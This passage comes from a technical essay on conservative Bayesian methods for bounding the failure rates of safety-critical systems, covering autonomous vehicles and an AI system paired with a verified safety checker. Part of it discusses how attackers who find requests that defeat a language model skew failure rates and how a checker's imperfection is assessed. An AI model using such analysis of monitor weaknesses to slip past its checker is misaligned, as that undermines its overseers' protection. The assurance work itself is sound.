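In some cases, an agreed statement of what to prove already exists. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's version of zlib, a compression program, follows the published standard for its data format. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in a little under two weeks. A comparator confirmed that the statement the agents proved matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's shared mathematical library. A new safety checker usually has no agreed statement to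 compare with, and whether the chosen property is the right one depends on the hazard.

Making proofs easier to produce clearly lowers the probability of imperfection for programs that would otherwise have had no proof. Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of errors that years of automated testing had missed in these libraries.

The gain is smaller for a checker that engineers would have verified anyway. If proof took little enough effort for them to cover the compiled code and all its connections, that would remove the 10⁻⁴ that Rushby assigns to gaps. The total would fall from 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and about nine tenths of the remainder would be doubt about the formal statements.

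Developers can also automate part of writing specifications. In Theorem's *lf-lean*, people define a generator once, and it produces the specification for each new task. The company reports that verification was 350 times as fast as manual work. But a mistake in the generator can enter every specification it produces, and the proofs will not reveal it.

Experience in service might support a claim that a simple program has no faults. If a developer used one process to build dozens of checkers, their service records would be the kind of evidence that Zhao and colleagues need. The records would also help test the specifications, because a checker with a wrong specification can fail in use even if its proof is sound. The process would have to stay the same, though, so a developer who switches to a new AI model every few months may have to start a new record each time.

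## Turning partial beliefs into a defensible failure rate

An assessor who has studied a system's design and tests might be 99% sure that its probability of failure on demand (pfd) is below 10⁻⁴. The safety case for the whole plant needs a single number, and using 10⁻⁴ would ignore the 1% doubt. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) recall in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that the assessors of Sizewell B faced this problem. At one stage, the assessors seemed to reason that because they were fairly confident of 10⁻⁴, claiming only 10⁻³ was cautious enough for that figure to be treated as the true value.

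The chance that the system fails on a randomly selected demand is the average of all the probabilities of failure on demand (pfds) the assessor thinks possible, each weighted by how likely the assessor thinks it is. If the pfd is equally likely to be 10⁻³ or 10⁻⁵, the average is about 5 × 10⁻⁴. High values dominate this average, so a small probability that the pfd is very bad can affect it more than a large probability that the pfd is good.

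### Why a convenient curve can mislead

Calculating the average requires a full prior distribution, which gives the assessor's probability for every range of pfds. Bishop and colleagues note that experts find it hard to state even one or two points on such a distribution, so analysts often choose a standard one that is easy to calculate with. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that this adds assumptions nobody has justified. Plenty of data would outweigh those assumptions, but a safety-critical system should produce few failures or none, and the conclusion then depends heavily on the chosen distribution.

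*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how large the effect can be. Under a uniform prior, which treats every pfd from zero to one as equally likely, 4,602 demands without failure give a 99% chance that the system will handle the next 46 demands. An assessor who states only that prior's probabilities that the pfd is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴ needs 46,861 failure-free demands for the same conclusion, about ten times as many. The difference comes entirely from how the probability is spread within those three ranges.

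Conservative Bayesian inference avoids these extra assumptions. The assessor states a few beliefs, and the calculation finds the most pessimistic result that any prior consistent with those beliefs could give.

### The worst case before testing

Suppose an assessor has confidence 1 − x that the pfd is no higher than y, and will say nothing more. The average is highest if every possible pfd is as high as this belief allows. The probability 1 − x then sits exactly at y, and the remaining x sits at a pfd of one, meaning a system that always fails. The average is

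(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

To claim 10⁻³ from a belief about 10⁻⁴, the assessor needs

x + 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁴x ≤ 10⁻³

which gives x ≤ 0.0009. The assessor must therefore be about 99.91% sure that the pfd is below 10⁻⁴.

The claimed failure rate can never be lower than the doubt x, however small y is. An assessor who is 99% sure that the rate is no higher than 10⁻⁵ can claim only about 10⁻², so claiming 10⁻³ "to be on the safe side" is still far too optimistic. Bishop and colleagues call the result disappointing and doubt that it has much practical use without test evidence.

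### What failure-free tests add

A single success rules out a pfd of one. After n successes, the worst case still puts probability 1 − x at y, but the remaining x is now at some other value z. A system with a pfd of z passes all n tests with probability (1 − z)ⁿ, so a system with a higher z would fail more often but is less likely to have passed. The worst z is roughly 1/n when n is small enough that 1/n is well above y.

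If an assessor is 99% confident that the pfd is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴, the worst-case average starts at about 10⁻² and falls to 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ after only 50 failure-free tests. It can never fall below 5 × 10⁻⁴, because the assessor has not specified how the 99% is spread below that value, and the worst case puts all of it exactly at 5 × 10⁻⁴.

As a long run of successes continues, it supports an ever lower failure rate if the assessor gives some probability θ to the system having no faults, and so a pfd of exactly zero. The table shows Bishop and colleagues' results for three assessors who are all 99% sure that the pfd is at most 5 × 10⁻⁴ and differ only in their value of θ.

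| Probability of no faults (θ) | Worst-case average, no tests | After 50 failure-free tests | After 1,000 failure-free tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 0.9 | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

An assessor can get nearly as far by stating only θ. Suppose θ is 0.9 and the assessor says nothing about the other 10%. Bishop and colleagues prove that the worst case puts all of that 10% at a single pfd, z. Since a system without faults is certain to pass, Bayes' theorem gives an average pfd after n failure-free tests of

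(1 − θ) × z × (1 − z)ⁿ / (θ + (1 − θ) × (1 − z)ⁿ)

For n = 1,000, this is highest when z is about 0.00104, where (1 − z)ⁿ is about 0.353. The numerator is then 0.1 × 0.00104 × 0.353, or 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, and the denominator is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.353, or 0.935, so the maximum is about 3.9 × 10⁻⁵. A uniform prior with the same tests would give about 10⁻³, which is about 25 times as high.

For large n, the worst case is close to 0.04/n when θ is 0.9, so ten times as many tests support a claim ten times as strong. The result depends mostly on the belief that there may be no faults, so the calculation suits a simple checker much better than a complex AI system.

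### Each question has its own worst case

The same prior gives a 96.2% probability that the system has no faults after the 1,000 tests, as Bishop and colleagues also report, but this value is not conservative. The prior puts the 10% doubt at a pfd of about one in a thousand, where it raises the failure rate most, and the tests then remove much of that doubt. For a claim that there are no faults, the worst case puts the doubt at a pfd just above zero, where no test can remove it, so the probability stays at 90%.

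Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, warn against taking the worst prior for one question and reusing it for another. No prior is the worst for every question, so the reused prior can make the assessor too optimistic. The assessor has to redo the calculation whenever the claim changes, for example from an average failure rate to the chance of surviving the next year.

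### How many miles an autonomous vehicle needs

In 2013, American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that an autonomous vehicle would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it was at least as safe. Zhao and colleagues asked how much an assessor's earlier beliefs could reduce this distance.

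In the example, the developers aim for a fatality rate a hundred times lower than that of human drivers. Before road testing begins, the assessor is 90% sure that they have met this goal. The worst case puts this 90% probability exactly at the goal and the other 10% just above the human rate, where road testing is least likely to reveal that the system is more dangerous than human drivers.

The odds that the vehicle is at least as safe as a human driver therefore start at 9 to 1. For 95% confidence they must reach 19 to 1, so the test has to multiply them by 19/9, or about 2.1. After n miles without a fatality, the odds have grown by a factor of about

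e^(n × (1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰))

This reaches 2.1 after about 69 million miles, a quarter of the distance that testing alone would take.

However, the assessor held most of this confidence before any road testing. An assessor who started out 95% sure that the developers had met their goal would need no road testing. One who started out 10% sure would need 476 million miles, more than testing alone would require. No amount of driving would support a claim that the fatality rate is below the developers' goal, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates.

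Zhao and colleagues suggest that a simple safety subsystem that does not rely on machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, could justify starting at 90%. Engineers could verify it by conventional methods. But they think nobody yet knows how to support beliefs strong enough for the safety levels people now want from these vehicles.

After a single fatality, the worst case puts the assessor's 90% at the lowest rate considered possible, 10⁻¹⁵ per mile in this example, instead of at the developers' goal. A fatality would be extremely unlikely at that rate, so it counts heavily against the optimistic belief. By the same method, the vehicle would need about 1.6 billion miles to show that it was as safe as a human driver.

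Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, had driven more than 20 million autonomous miles by 2020, too few for any of these claims. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Fortune, 2026) reports the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. If no fatality counted against the cars, those miles would be almost enough for Kalra and Paddock's test and nearly four times the 69 million miles. With one fatality, they would be about a sixth of the conservative requirement.

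Waymo also found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. Injury crashes are common enough to count, so this comparison needs no prior belief about the design. But it doesn't establish the cars' rate of fatal crashes.

Smaller claims are much easier to support. For example, the target might be one failure in 1,000 miles, while the developers' goal is one in 10,000. If the assessor is 90% sure that the developers have met their goal, about 830 failure-free miles are enough for 95% confidence that the system meets the target. Testing alone would take about 3,000.

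### When the system changes

All these calculations assume that the vehicle stays the same, but developers update its software throughout testing. One response is to study the trend. In 2019, Zhao and colleagues applied several statistical models to 51 months of Waymo's disengagements, in which control passed to a human driver. Once corrected for past bias, most of the models predicted a median distance of roughly 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

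Such forecasts can help a company plan its testing, but Zhao and colleagues reject them as grounds for a safety claim. The latest update might have broken the trend and greatly increased the failure rate, and the models would not reflect this until the next failure.

The assessor can also argue that the new version is probably no worse than the old one. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a fatality, which was enough for the claim above. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, it needs no further testing. With 99% confidence, it needs about 19 million fatality-free miles of its own, according to Zhao and colleagues. With 80% confidence, it needs about 170 million, more than twice what the old version needed from scratch.

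Past a certain point, more good experience with the old version reduces confidence in the new one. In the worst case allowed by the assessor's doubt, the old version was almost perfectly safe and the new one falls just short of the target. The longer the old version runs without a fatality, the better its record fits this case.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, show that a slightly different belief removes the problem. They ask how confident the assessor is that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true failure rate, and call this "unconditional improvement". If that confidence is 99%, a long enough failure-free record for the old version can raise confidence in the new one to 99% before it has run. More experience with the old version can't raise it any further.

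One of their examples is adding an independent safety monitor to an existing system. If either the old system or the monitor can bring about a safe state, the pair is never worse than the old system alone, however good or bad the old system was. The exception is when the designers have made a mistake, such as adding a monitor that creates a new danger, like the one that blanked the displays on Flight 903.

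Retraining the primary system can improve performance without improving safety, and it can introduce failures that the old version did not have. A developer who adds a checker to an unchanged AI model can carry over much of the model's record, but has a much weaker case for doing so after replacing the model.

### When the tests are not independent

The formulas so far also assume that the result of one test does not affect the chance of success in the next. In practice, failures can cluster. A vehicle may enter a storm that makes a series of mistakes likely, or one error may corrupt a program's memory and cause others.

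*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) adds a second unknown to the model, the chance that one failure follows another. In the extreme case, a system that passes its first test passes all the rest, so a million tests provide no more evidence than one. A system with a pfd of 10⁻⁴ would then have a 99.99% chance of passing any number of tests.

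In the examples, the assessor sees a 5% chance that successive results are linked in this way. As failure-free tests accumulate, the conservative confidence in the system rises, peaks and then falls towards zero. It falls because a system with even a tiny, independent chance of failure on each test would eventually fail. A long enough clean record therefore fits the clustering explanation better, and under that explanation the system may be quite unreliable.

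*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that confidence levels off instead of falling if the system might have no faults, because a faultless system would also pass every test. If an assessor gives a 70% probability to there being no faults and a 5% probability to clustering, the paper's formula gives a limit of about 93% on confidence in a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁴. More tests of the same kind cannot raise this limit, so the assessor has to look for other evidence, for instance that the test cases were not unusually easy and that the testers would have noticed a failure.

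For systems that nobody expects to be faultless, a few isolated failures can in the long run give more confidence than none, because they are evidence that failures don't cluster. A perfect score means little if the tests may all have effectively repeated the same test.

### When conditions vary

Popov (2025) argues in *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic* that a single failure rate doesn't account for differences in driving conditions. A car tested mostly on quiet motorways can have an excellent record and then fail often in city traffic. He proposes estimating a separate accident rate for each driving condition, along with how often each condition occurs.

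Popov's constructed example has five driving conditions, and the assessor expects the most dangerous one to make up 10% of driving. Five cars then drive 500 miles in total without an accident, including 127 miles in the most dangerous condition. In a model with a single accident rate, this raises the probability that the rate is at most 0.002 per mile from 41% to 56%. In Popov's model, the probability falls to 36%.

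Popov's model gives the lower figure because it uses the same miles to update both how safe each condition is and how often it occurs. Each condition now looks slightly safer, but the most dangerous one seems to make up about 23% of driving instead of 10%, so the expected number of accidents per 10,000 miles rises from about 23 to 25. If the assessor kept the original mix of conditions, it would fall to about 20. The result therefore depends on treating the test miles as a sample of future driving, which would be wrong if the testers had chosen hard roads on purpose.

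Popov also finds that conservative Bayesian inference is too optimistic here, with a probability of 54%, but this figure overstates the problem. It comes from treating the assessor's 41% belief in a rate of at most 0.002 as a belief in a rate of at most 0.001. Without that change, the worst case leaves the probability at 41%, still higher than the 36% in Popov's model.

Salako and Muhammad reply in part that the method's conservatism is "relative, not absolute". A prior is the worst case only for a particular claim, set of beliefs, body of evidence and statistical model. If the model leaves out changing conditions, no choice of prior can correct for the omission. This explains why the single-rate calculation can be optimistic, but it also supports Popov's practical point that assessors should record where the miles were driven as well as how many there were.

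*Dynamic safety assessment of Autonomous Vehicle based on Multivariate Bayesian Inference (DyAVSA)* (Popov, 2025) explains that a safety claim based on an accurate fleet average can still understate the risk to passengers whose cars spend most of their time in harder conditions. Popov proposes that each car combine its own record of conditions with accident data from the whole fleet. The American, British and German accident databases he examined were not detailed enough to test the idea, so the size of the problem on real roads is still unknown.

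### Where the numbers come from

Conservative Bayesian inference needs fewer numbers than a full prior, but a sceptic may still doubt that a number like "90% sure" means anything. Bishop and colleagues accept part of this criticism, because people are known to be very poor at estimating extreme probabilities, such as the chance that a pfd is below some tiny value. Like Littlewood in 2000, they expect experts to be more comfortable judging whether a simple, carefully verified system has no faults at all. The record of similar systems can inform that judgement, as Zhao and colleagues suggest, but it is rarely long enough to give a precise number.

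Assessors who refuse to state a number still have to make a judgement. The Sizewell B assessors eventually accepted a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³, but Bishop and colleagues found no clear answer to how confident the assessors were in that figure or how confident they needed to be. IEC 61508, a widely used safety standard, sets levels for failure rates but doesn't specify how confident an assessor must be that a system meets them. A British study group later discussed requiring assessors to be "as confident as reasonably practicable", but nobody had taken up the idea by 2011.

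Stating the initial confidence as a number also lets other people test how much the result depends on it. In the vehicle example, lowering it from 90% to 10% raises the required distance from 69 million to 476 million miles. A regulator can then see that the argument depends mainly on the initial confidence and ask for evidence to support it. Using the method this way seems better than treating its output as a measured failure rate.

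Popov instead objects that the method is too sensitive to failures. When he adds two accidents to the 500 miles in his example, the confidence it gives that the accident rate is at most 0.002 drops from 54% to about 0.003%. His own model gives 34%. He doubts that a method this sensitive is useful in practice.

Salako and Muhammad's 2025 paper explains where this sensitivity comes from. Earlier researchers had mostly solved special cases, but the paper's theorem gives the worst-case chance of handling any number of future demands, for any number of stated beliefs and past failures. If an assessor has given probabilities for only two ranges of pfd and the system then fails even once, the worst-case chance of future success is zero, no matter how many times the system has succeeded.

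For example, an assessor might be 90% sure that a system has no faults and say nothing about the other 10%. If the system then fails, it must have a fault, so only the 10% case remains. The assessor has given no reason why the pfd in that case should not be close to one.

Salako and Muhammad consider it misguided to call this too conservative, because the assessor has stated no belief that rules it out. The remedy is to justify the further belief that the system is very reliable even if it is not perfect. In their example with three ranges, one failure raises the required number of demands only from 46,861 to 52,320. But if the assessor's beliefs about low pfds are too weak, some claims cannot be supported after a single failure, no matter how many demands succeed.

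### Applying the method to language models

The x + y − xy bound applies unchanged to a language model because it requires no assumptions about how the system works or was tested. Suppose a developer is 95% sure that a model gives dangerous help in fewer than one in 100,000 relevant requests. From this belief alone, the developer can claim only that the chance of dangerous help on a given relevant request is at most about one in 20. To claim a chance of at most one in 1,000, the developer would have to be more than 99.9% sure of the one-in-100,000 rate.

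Test results can improve on this. The most effective belief would be that the system will never fail dangerously, but nobody could reasonably be 90% sure of that for a large language model. Assessing one is therefore like assessing a vehicle, where the assessor believes that the developers have probably met a demanding goal.

With a target pfd of 10⁻³, a goal of 10⁻⁴ and 90% confidence in the goal, the calculation for the vehicle gave about 830 failure-free tests. If the model fails once, and the assessor considers any pfd down to 10⁻⁶ possible, the number rises to about 7,700. A language model can answer thousands of test requests in a day, so both numbers are practical, but the tests may not meet the conditions behind the calculation.

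Testers often produce many requests by varying a few templates. A model that handles one variant will probably handle most of the others, so 10,000 requests from 100 templates may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests. An assessor could cautiously count templates instead of requests, but the required number of tests would then be much harder to reach.

The mix of requests is even less stable than the mix of roads because some requests come from attackers. An attacker who finds a request that defeats a model can repeat it and share it with others, so a failure rate measured on ordinary use is a poor guide to the rate under attack. Popov's remedy of separate rates would help, with one for ordinary users and another for attackers. The assessor would still need a defensible limit on the share of traffic that comes from attackers, which a developer can't get by testing the model.

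## Combining doubts about the AI system and the checker

To use the bound pA × pB, an assessor needs the AI system's probability of failure on demand (pfd) and the probability that the checker is imperfect, but nobody knows either number exactly. The assessor can turn partial beliefs about either one into a cautious figure, but can't always multiply the two figures, because evidence about one system may change the assessor's beliefs about the other.

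### When one failure casts doubt on both systems

The independence behind the product bound holds only for known values of pA and pB. An assessor who is unsure of these values may take a failure of the AI system as a sign that the developers of both systems misunderstood the requirements. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* says that assessors likely cannot reasonably treat their beliefs about pA and pB as independent.

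Littlewood and Rushby therefore average the product over the assessor's joint beliefs, meaning every combination of pA and pB, weighted by how likely the assessor thinks it is:

P(pair fails) ≤ E[pA × pB] = E[pA] × E[pB] + Cov(pA, pB)

The covariance is positive if the assessor thinks the checker is more likely to be bad when the AI system is bad. The formula has the same form as the one for two fallible channels, but it averages over the possibilities the assessor considers instead of over demands.

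Suppose the assessor sees a 10% chance that the requirements were misunderstood, which would make both systems a hundred times worse.

| Scenario | Probability | pA | pB | pA × pB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements understood | 90% | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁷ |
| Requirements misunderstood | 10% | 10⁻² | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻³ |
| Average | | 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 1.1 × 10⁻² | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

Multiplying the two averages gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, but the average of the product is about eight times higher. Nearly all of that higher average comes from the second scenario.

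If the AI system then fails on its first test, the probability of a misunderstanding rises from 10% to 92%, and the average of pB from about 1% to 9%. If it instead fails once in 1,000 tests, the probability of a misunderstanding drops to about 0.05%, because misunderstood requirements would have caused about ten failures. So a failure of the AI system can raise or lower confidence in the checker, depending on how many failures the assessor expected.

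Littlewood and Rushby argue that only a shared cause of this kind should link the two beliefs. An assessor may notice that the AI system fails more often on some types of demand, but a machine-checked proof of the checker covers easy and hard demands alike. Conversely, difficulty in verifying part of the checker is no reason to distrust a failure rate measured by testing the AI system. This argument is convincing for the proof but less so for the specification, since people may well make mistakes about the same unusual situations in which the AI system fails. Littlewood and Rushby would count such a mistake as a shared cause and give it a separate term in the bound.

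### Multiply the claims and add the doubts

Few people can say how strongly their beliefs about two unknown quantities are linked. *Conservative reasoning about the probability of failure on demand* (Littlewood and Povyakalo, 2013) gives a method that doesn't require them to. The assessor makes a claim about each system and states how much they doubt it. The claim for the pair is the product of the two claims, and the doubt about it is at most the sum of the two doubts.

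For example, an assessor might be 95% sure that pA is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% sure that pB is below 10⁻⁴. If both claims are true, the pair's pfd is below 10⁻⁸. The chance that at least one is false is at most 15% (5% + 10%), however the doubts are related. The assessor can therefore be at least 85% confident in that bound on the pair's pfd.

Allowing for any possible link between the two doubts lowers confidence very little here. If the doubts were independent, the probability that both claims are true would be 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%.

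An assessor can also make several claims about each system and combine them in pairs. In Littlewood and Povyakalo's example, the assessor is 95% sure that pA is below 10⁻⁵ and 99% sure that it is below 10⁻³. The assessor is also 95% sure that pB is below 10⁻² and 99.9% sure that it is below 10⁻¹.

| Claim about pA | Claim about pB | Claim for the pair | Confidence of at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁴ | 98.9% |
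| 10⁻³ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁵ | 94.0% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ | 94.9% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ | 90.0% |

The third row has both a stronger claim and more confidence than the second. This is possible because the percentages are lower limits, and some are more cautious than others. Anyone who is 94.9% sure of 10⁻⁶ is at least as sure of 10⁻⁵, so the second row is redundant.

### The average can still be very high

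Even if an assessor is 85% confident that the pair's pfd is below 10⁻⁸, or one failure in a hundred million demands, the average pfd can be much higher because it also includes the 15% chance that the pfd is not below 10⁻⁸. If the assessor keeps only the combined statement, the x + y − xy bound for a single system allows an average as high as 0.15.

Keeping the two original beliefs separate gives a better bound. In the worst case that they allow:

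- Both claims are true with a probability of 90%, which contributes about 10⁻⁸ to the average.
- Only the claim about the AI system is true with a probability of 5%. The checker is then useless, but the AI system fails only once in 10,000 demands, so this contributes 5 × 10⁻⁶.
- Both claims are false with a probability of 5%. The AI system then always fails and the checker never helps, which contributes 0.05.

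The total is about 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands. Littlewood and Povyakalo show that the bound is usually close to the smaller of the two doubts, because the probability that both claims are false can't exceed the probability that the less doubtful one is false. Changing the claims from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶ would barely affect the bound.

This worst case is implausible for an AI system that has passed thousands of tests, because a system that always fails would have passed none. Littlewood and Povyakalo have heard assessors say they are confident of one limit and certain of a weaker one. If the assessor in this example is also certain that pA is below 10⁻², the bound falls from 0.05 to about 5 × 10⁻⁴. If the assessor is certain that pB is below 10⁻² as well, the bound falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶.

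The first certainty is much easier to justify. A system with a pfd of 10⁻² would have almost no chance of passing 4,600 representative tests. No comparable test can rule out a high pB, because nobody can draw thousands of checkers from the same development process and inspect each one. Testing the AI system enough to exclude very high failure rates may therefore improve the pair's average more than further work on an already good checker.

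An assessor who can state an average and a standard deviation for each unknown has another option. Littlewood and Povyakalo prove that

E[pA × pB] < (mean of pA + its standard deviation) × (mean of pB + its standard deviation)

In the example about misunderstood requirements, this gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, safely above the true value of 1.0 × 10⁻⁴. The formula also shows how much pessimism assessors need to build into their figures for pA and pB before multiplying them, which the licensing engineers never worked out for their two pfds. A margin of one standard deviation in each figure is always enough.

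Another of their results is too optimistic. It applies to an assessor who is also certain that the average of each unknown is no higher than the claimed value. With claims of 10⁻⁵ for pA and 10⁻² for pB, each held with 95% confidence, the result puts the pair's average pfd at no more than 2 × 10⁻⁶. But those beliefs are consistent with a five-in-a-million chance that the AI system always fails and the checker is certain to be faulty, which alone would add 5 × 10⁻⁶ to the average. A safe limit in this case is 10⁻⁵, the highest average that the assessor allows for the AI system alone.

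### A checker that almost never fails

Perfection is difficult to support by testing, because a checker with an extremely rare fault passes the same tests as a perfect one. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, avoid having to distinguish the two. They call a checker "quasi-perfect" if its pfd is no higher than some tiny value ε, which includes a pfd of zero. If pB now stands for the probability that the checker is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes

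pfd of the pair ≤ ε × (1 − pB) + pA × pB

The second term is the old bound, and the first is new. A quasi-perfect checker can still fail, with a pfd of at most ε. The pair fails only if the checker does, so with a quasi-perfect checker the pair's pfd is also at most ε.

The bound can't fall much below ε, however good the AI system is. With ε = 10⁻⁷ and claims of 10⁻⁴ for both pA and pB, the claim for the pair weakens from 10⁻⁸ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷. If pA is 10⁻⁵ and pB is 10⁻², the figure for the pair only doubles, from 10⁻⁷ to about 2 × 10⁻⁷.

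In return, failure-free tests of the checker become much more informative. Let θ again be the probability that the checker is perfect, and x the probability that its pfd is above some larger value y. After n failure-free tests, the probability that it is quasi-perfect is at least

θ / (θ + (1 − θ − x)(1 − ε)ⁿ + x(1 − y)ⁿ)

Setting ε = 0 gives the earlier formula for perfection, in which the middle term never shrinks. If ε is positive, the middle term eventually shrinks toward zero and the probability approaches one.

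Zhao and colleagues compare the two approaches for a primary system with a pfd of at most 10⁻⁴. They set ε to 10⁻⁶ and assume that at least 90% of the programs from the checker's development process are perfect and at least 7.4% fail on more than about one demand in 730. Each of these three beliefs carries 5% doubt, so the results hold with at least 85% confidence.

| Failure-free tests of the checker | Bound on the pair's pfd, using perfection | Bound on the pair's pfd, using quasi-perfection |
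|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000,000 | 2.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

Quasi-perfection gives the better bound only when the number of tests exceeds about 1/ε. The gain is larger for an assessor with less initial confidence in the development process. If only 22% of the programs the process produces are perfect, roughly the share that never failed in Knight and Leveson's experiment, ten million tests reduce the bound from 7.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. An assessor can calculate both bounds and use the smaller one.

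The right ε depends on how many demands the system will face. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years. For a 99% chance of no failure in those 100 demands, ε can be as high as 10⁻⁴. But a checker with an ε of 10⁻⁴ adds nothing to the bound for a primary system whose pfd is also 10⁻⁴. An AI service with 10,000 demands a day for ten years would need an ε of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the same 99% chance. It would also need several billion failure-free tests before quasi-perfection became useful. For such a service, quasi-perfection makes sense mainly when the target is a low failure rate and some failures are tolerable.

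A reviewer of the paper doubted that assessors who won't describe their full beliefs would be more willing to state a few points on the curve, since a mistake would have the same legal consequences. Zhao and colleagues agreed that the task is still difficult but said it is much simpler when assessors don't have to judge how the beliefs are linked. They added that an assessor who can't state even these few beliefs should decline to make a claim.

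### One box or two channels

Assessors also have to decide what to record when they test the AI system and the checker together. With a black-box model, they record only whether the pair failed. With a white-box, or two-channel, model, they also record whether each system failed. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, argues that the black-box model can be too optimistic, and that the two-channel model can give absurd results if it keeps Littlewood and Rushby's worst-case assumption.

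In his example, the primary system's pfd is between zero and 0.01, with an average of about 10⁻³, and the checker has a 50% chance of being perfect. As in the product bound, an imperfect checker fails whenever the primary system does. The pair then receives 5,000 demands. The table shows the resulting probability that the checker is perfect, calculated from these starting beliefs.

| Result of 5,000 tests | One-box model | Two-channel model |
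|---|---|---|
| No failures | 86% | 50% |
| Primary system fails once, checker works | 86% | 100% |
| Checker fails once, primary system works | 86% | 0% |
| Both fail on the same demand | 0% | 0% |

The one-box model gives the same answer in the first three rows because the pair succeeded every time. This is wrong in the third row, where the checker has failed and so can't be perfect.

The first row is less obvious. In the most cautious version of the two-channel model, a faulty checker fails on the same demands as the primary system. Since the primary system never failed, even a faulty checker would have had a clean record, so the tests give no evidence about whether the checker has a fault. In the one-box model, the 5,000 successes instead count as evidence for a perfect checker, although the primary system's good performance explains them all. The pair's average pfd is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁵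 in the one-box model and 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ in the cautious two-channel model. If a faulty checker would also fail on other demands, a clean record counts in the checker's favour, and the 50% rises.

The second row comes from the worst-case assumption, under which a single catch is enough to conclude that the checker is perfect. Popov calls this result implausible. It matters particularly for AI systems because a model with a pfd of 10⁻³ will fail about five times in 5,000 tests, so assessors will usually have some failures to account for.

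Popov also shows that beliefs about the two systems can start out independent and become linked through testing, even if neither system fails. In his earlier work with other starting beliefs, the one-box model was sometimes the less optimistic one, and he describes the 2021 example as contrived.

The criticism applies to the calculation in which Littlewood and Povyakalo used 2,000 failure-free demands to reduce the doubt about "not worse than independence". They acknowledged that this calculation treats the pair as a black box. The criticism does not affect the rule of multiplying claims and adding doubts, which starts from beliefs that already take account of all the evidence and never updates them with tests of the pair. Nor does it affect Zhao and colleagues' calculation, which uses tests of the checker itself.

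Littlewood commented on a draft of Popov's paper, but he and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. The closest later work is Salako and Muhammad's theorem, which gives the worst case after any number of failures, but only for a single pfd. They note that problems with several unknowns have worst cases of a similar form, so a version for two channels may be possible. That version could not assume that a faulty checker catches nothing, and the assessor would have to say how likely different sizes of fault are.

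Until then, assessors can at least record each system's result separately and test the checker on cases where the AI system has failed or where testers have planted a dangerous output. A long run in which the AI system behaves well may contain very few of these cases.

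## Common-cause failures and the floor they set

A common-cause failure occurs when both systems fail because of a single source, such as a shared sensor or a requirement that both teams misread. Littlewood and Rushby suggest a crude way to allow for such failures, which is to assume that any shared fault makes both systems useless and estimate only how likely it is that such a fault exists.

### One number for everything the systems share

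Let C be the assessors' probability that the AI system and the checker share a fault. Littlewood and Rushby put all of this probability on the worst possible case, in which the AI system is certain to fail (pA = 1) and the checker is certain to be imperfect (pB = 1). The product pA × pB is then one, so the pair fails on every demand. With the remaining probability, 1 − C, there is no shared fault. Averaging over both cases gives

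E[pA × pB] = C × 1 + (1 − C) × E[pA × pB, given no shared fault]

If C covers every reason for the assessors' beliefs about the two systems to be linked, the beliefs are independent in the second case. The average of the product is then the product of the averages, and

P(pair fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × PA × PB

Here PA and PB are the assessors' average values for pA and pB, assuming no shared fault. Littlewood and Rushby suggest 10⁻⁵ for C, 10⁻³ for PA and 10⁻² for PB. The bound is then 10⁻⁵ + 0.99999 × 10⁻⁵, or about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which is twice the product of PA and PB.

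| C | Bound with PA = 10⁻³ and PB = 10⁻² | Bound with PA = PB = 10⁻⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁴ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁵ |
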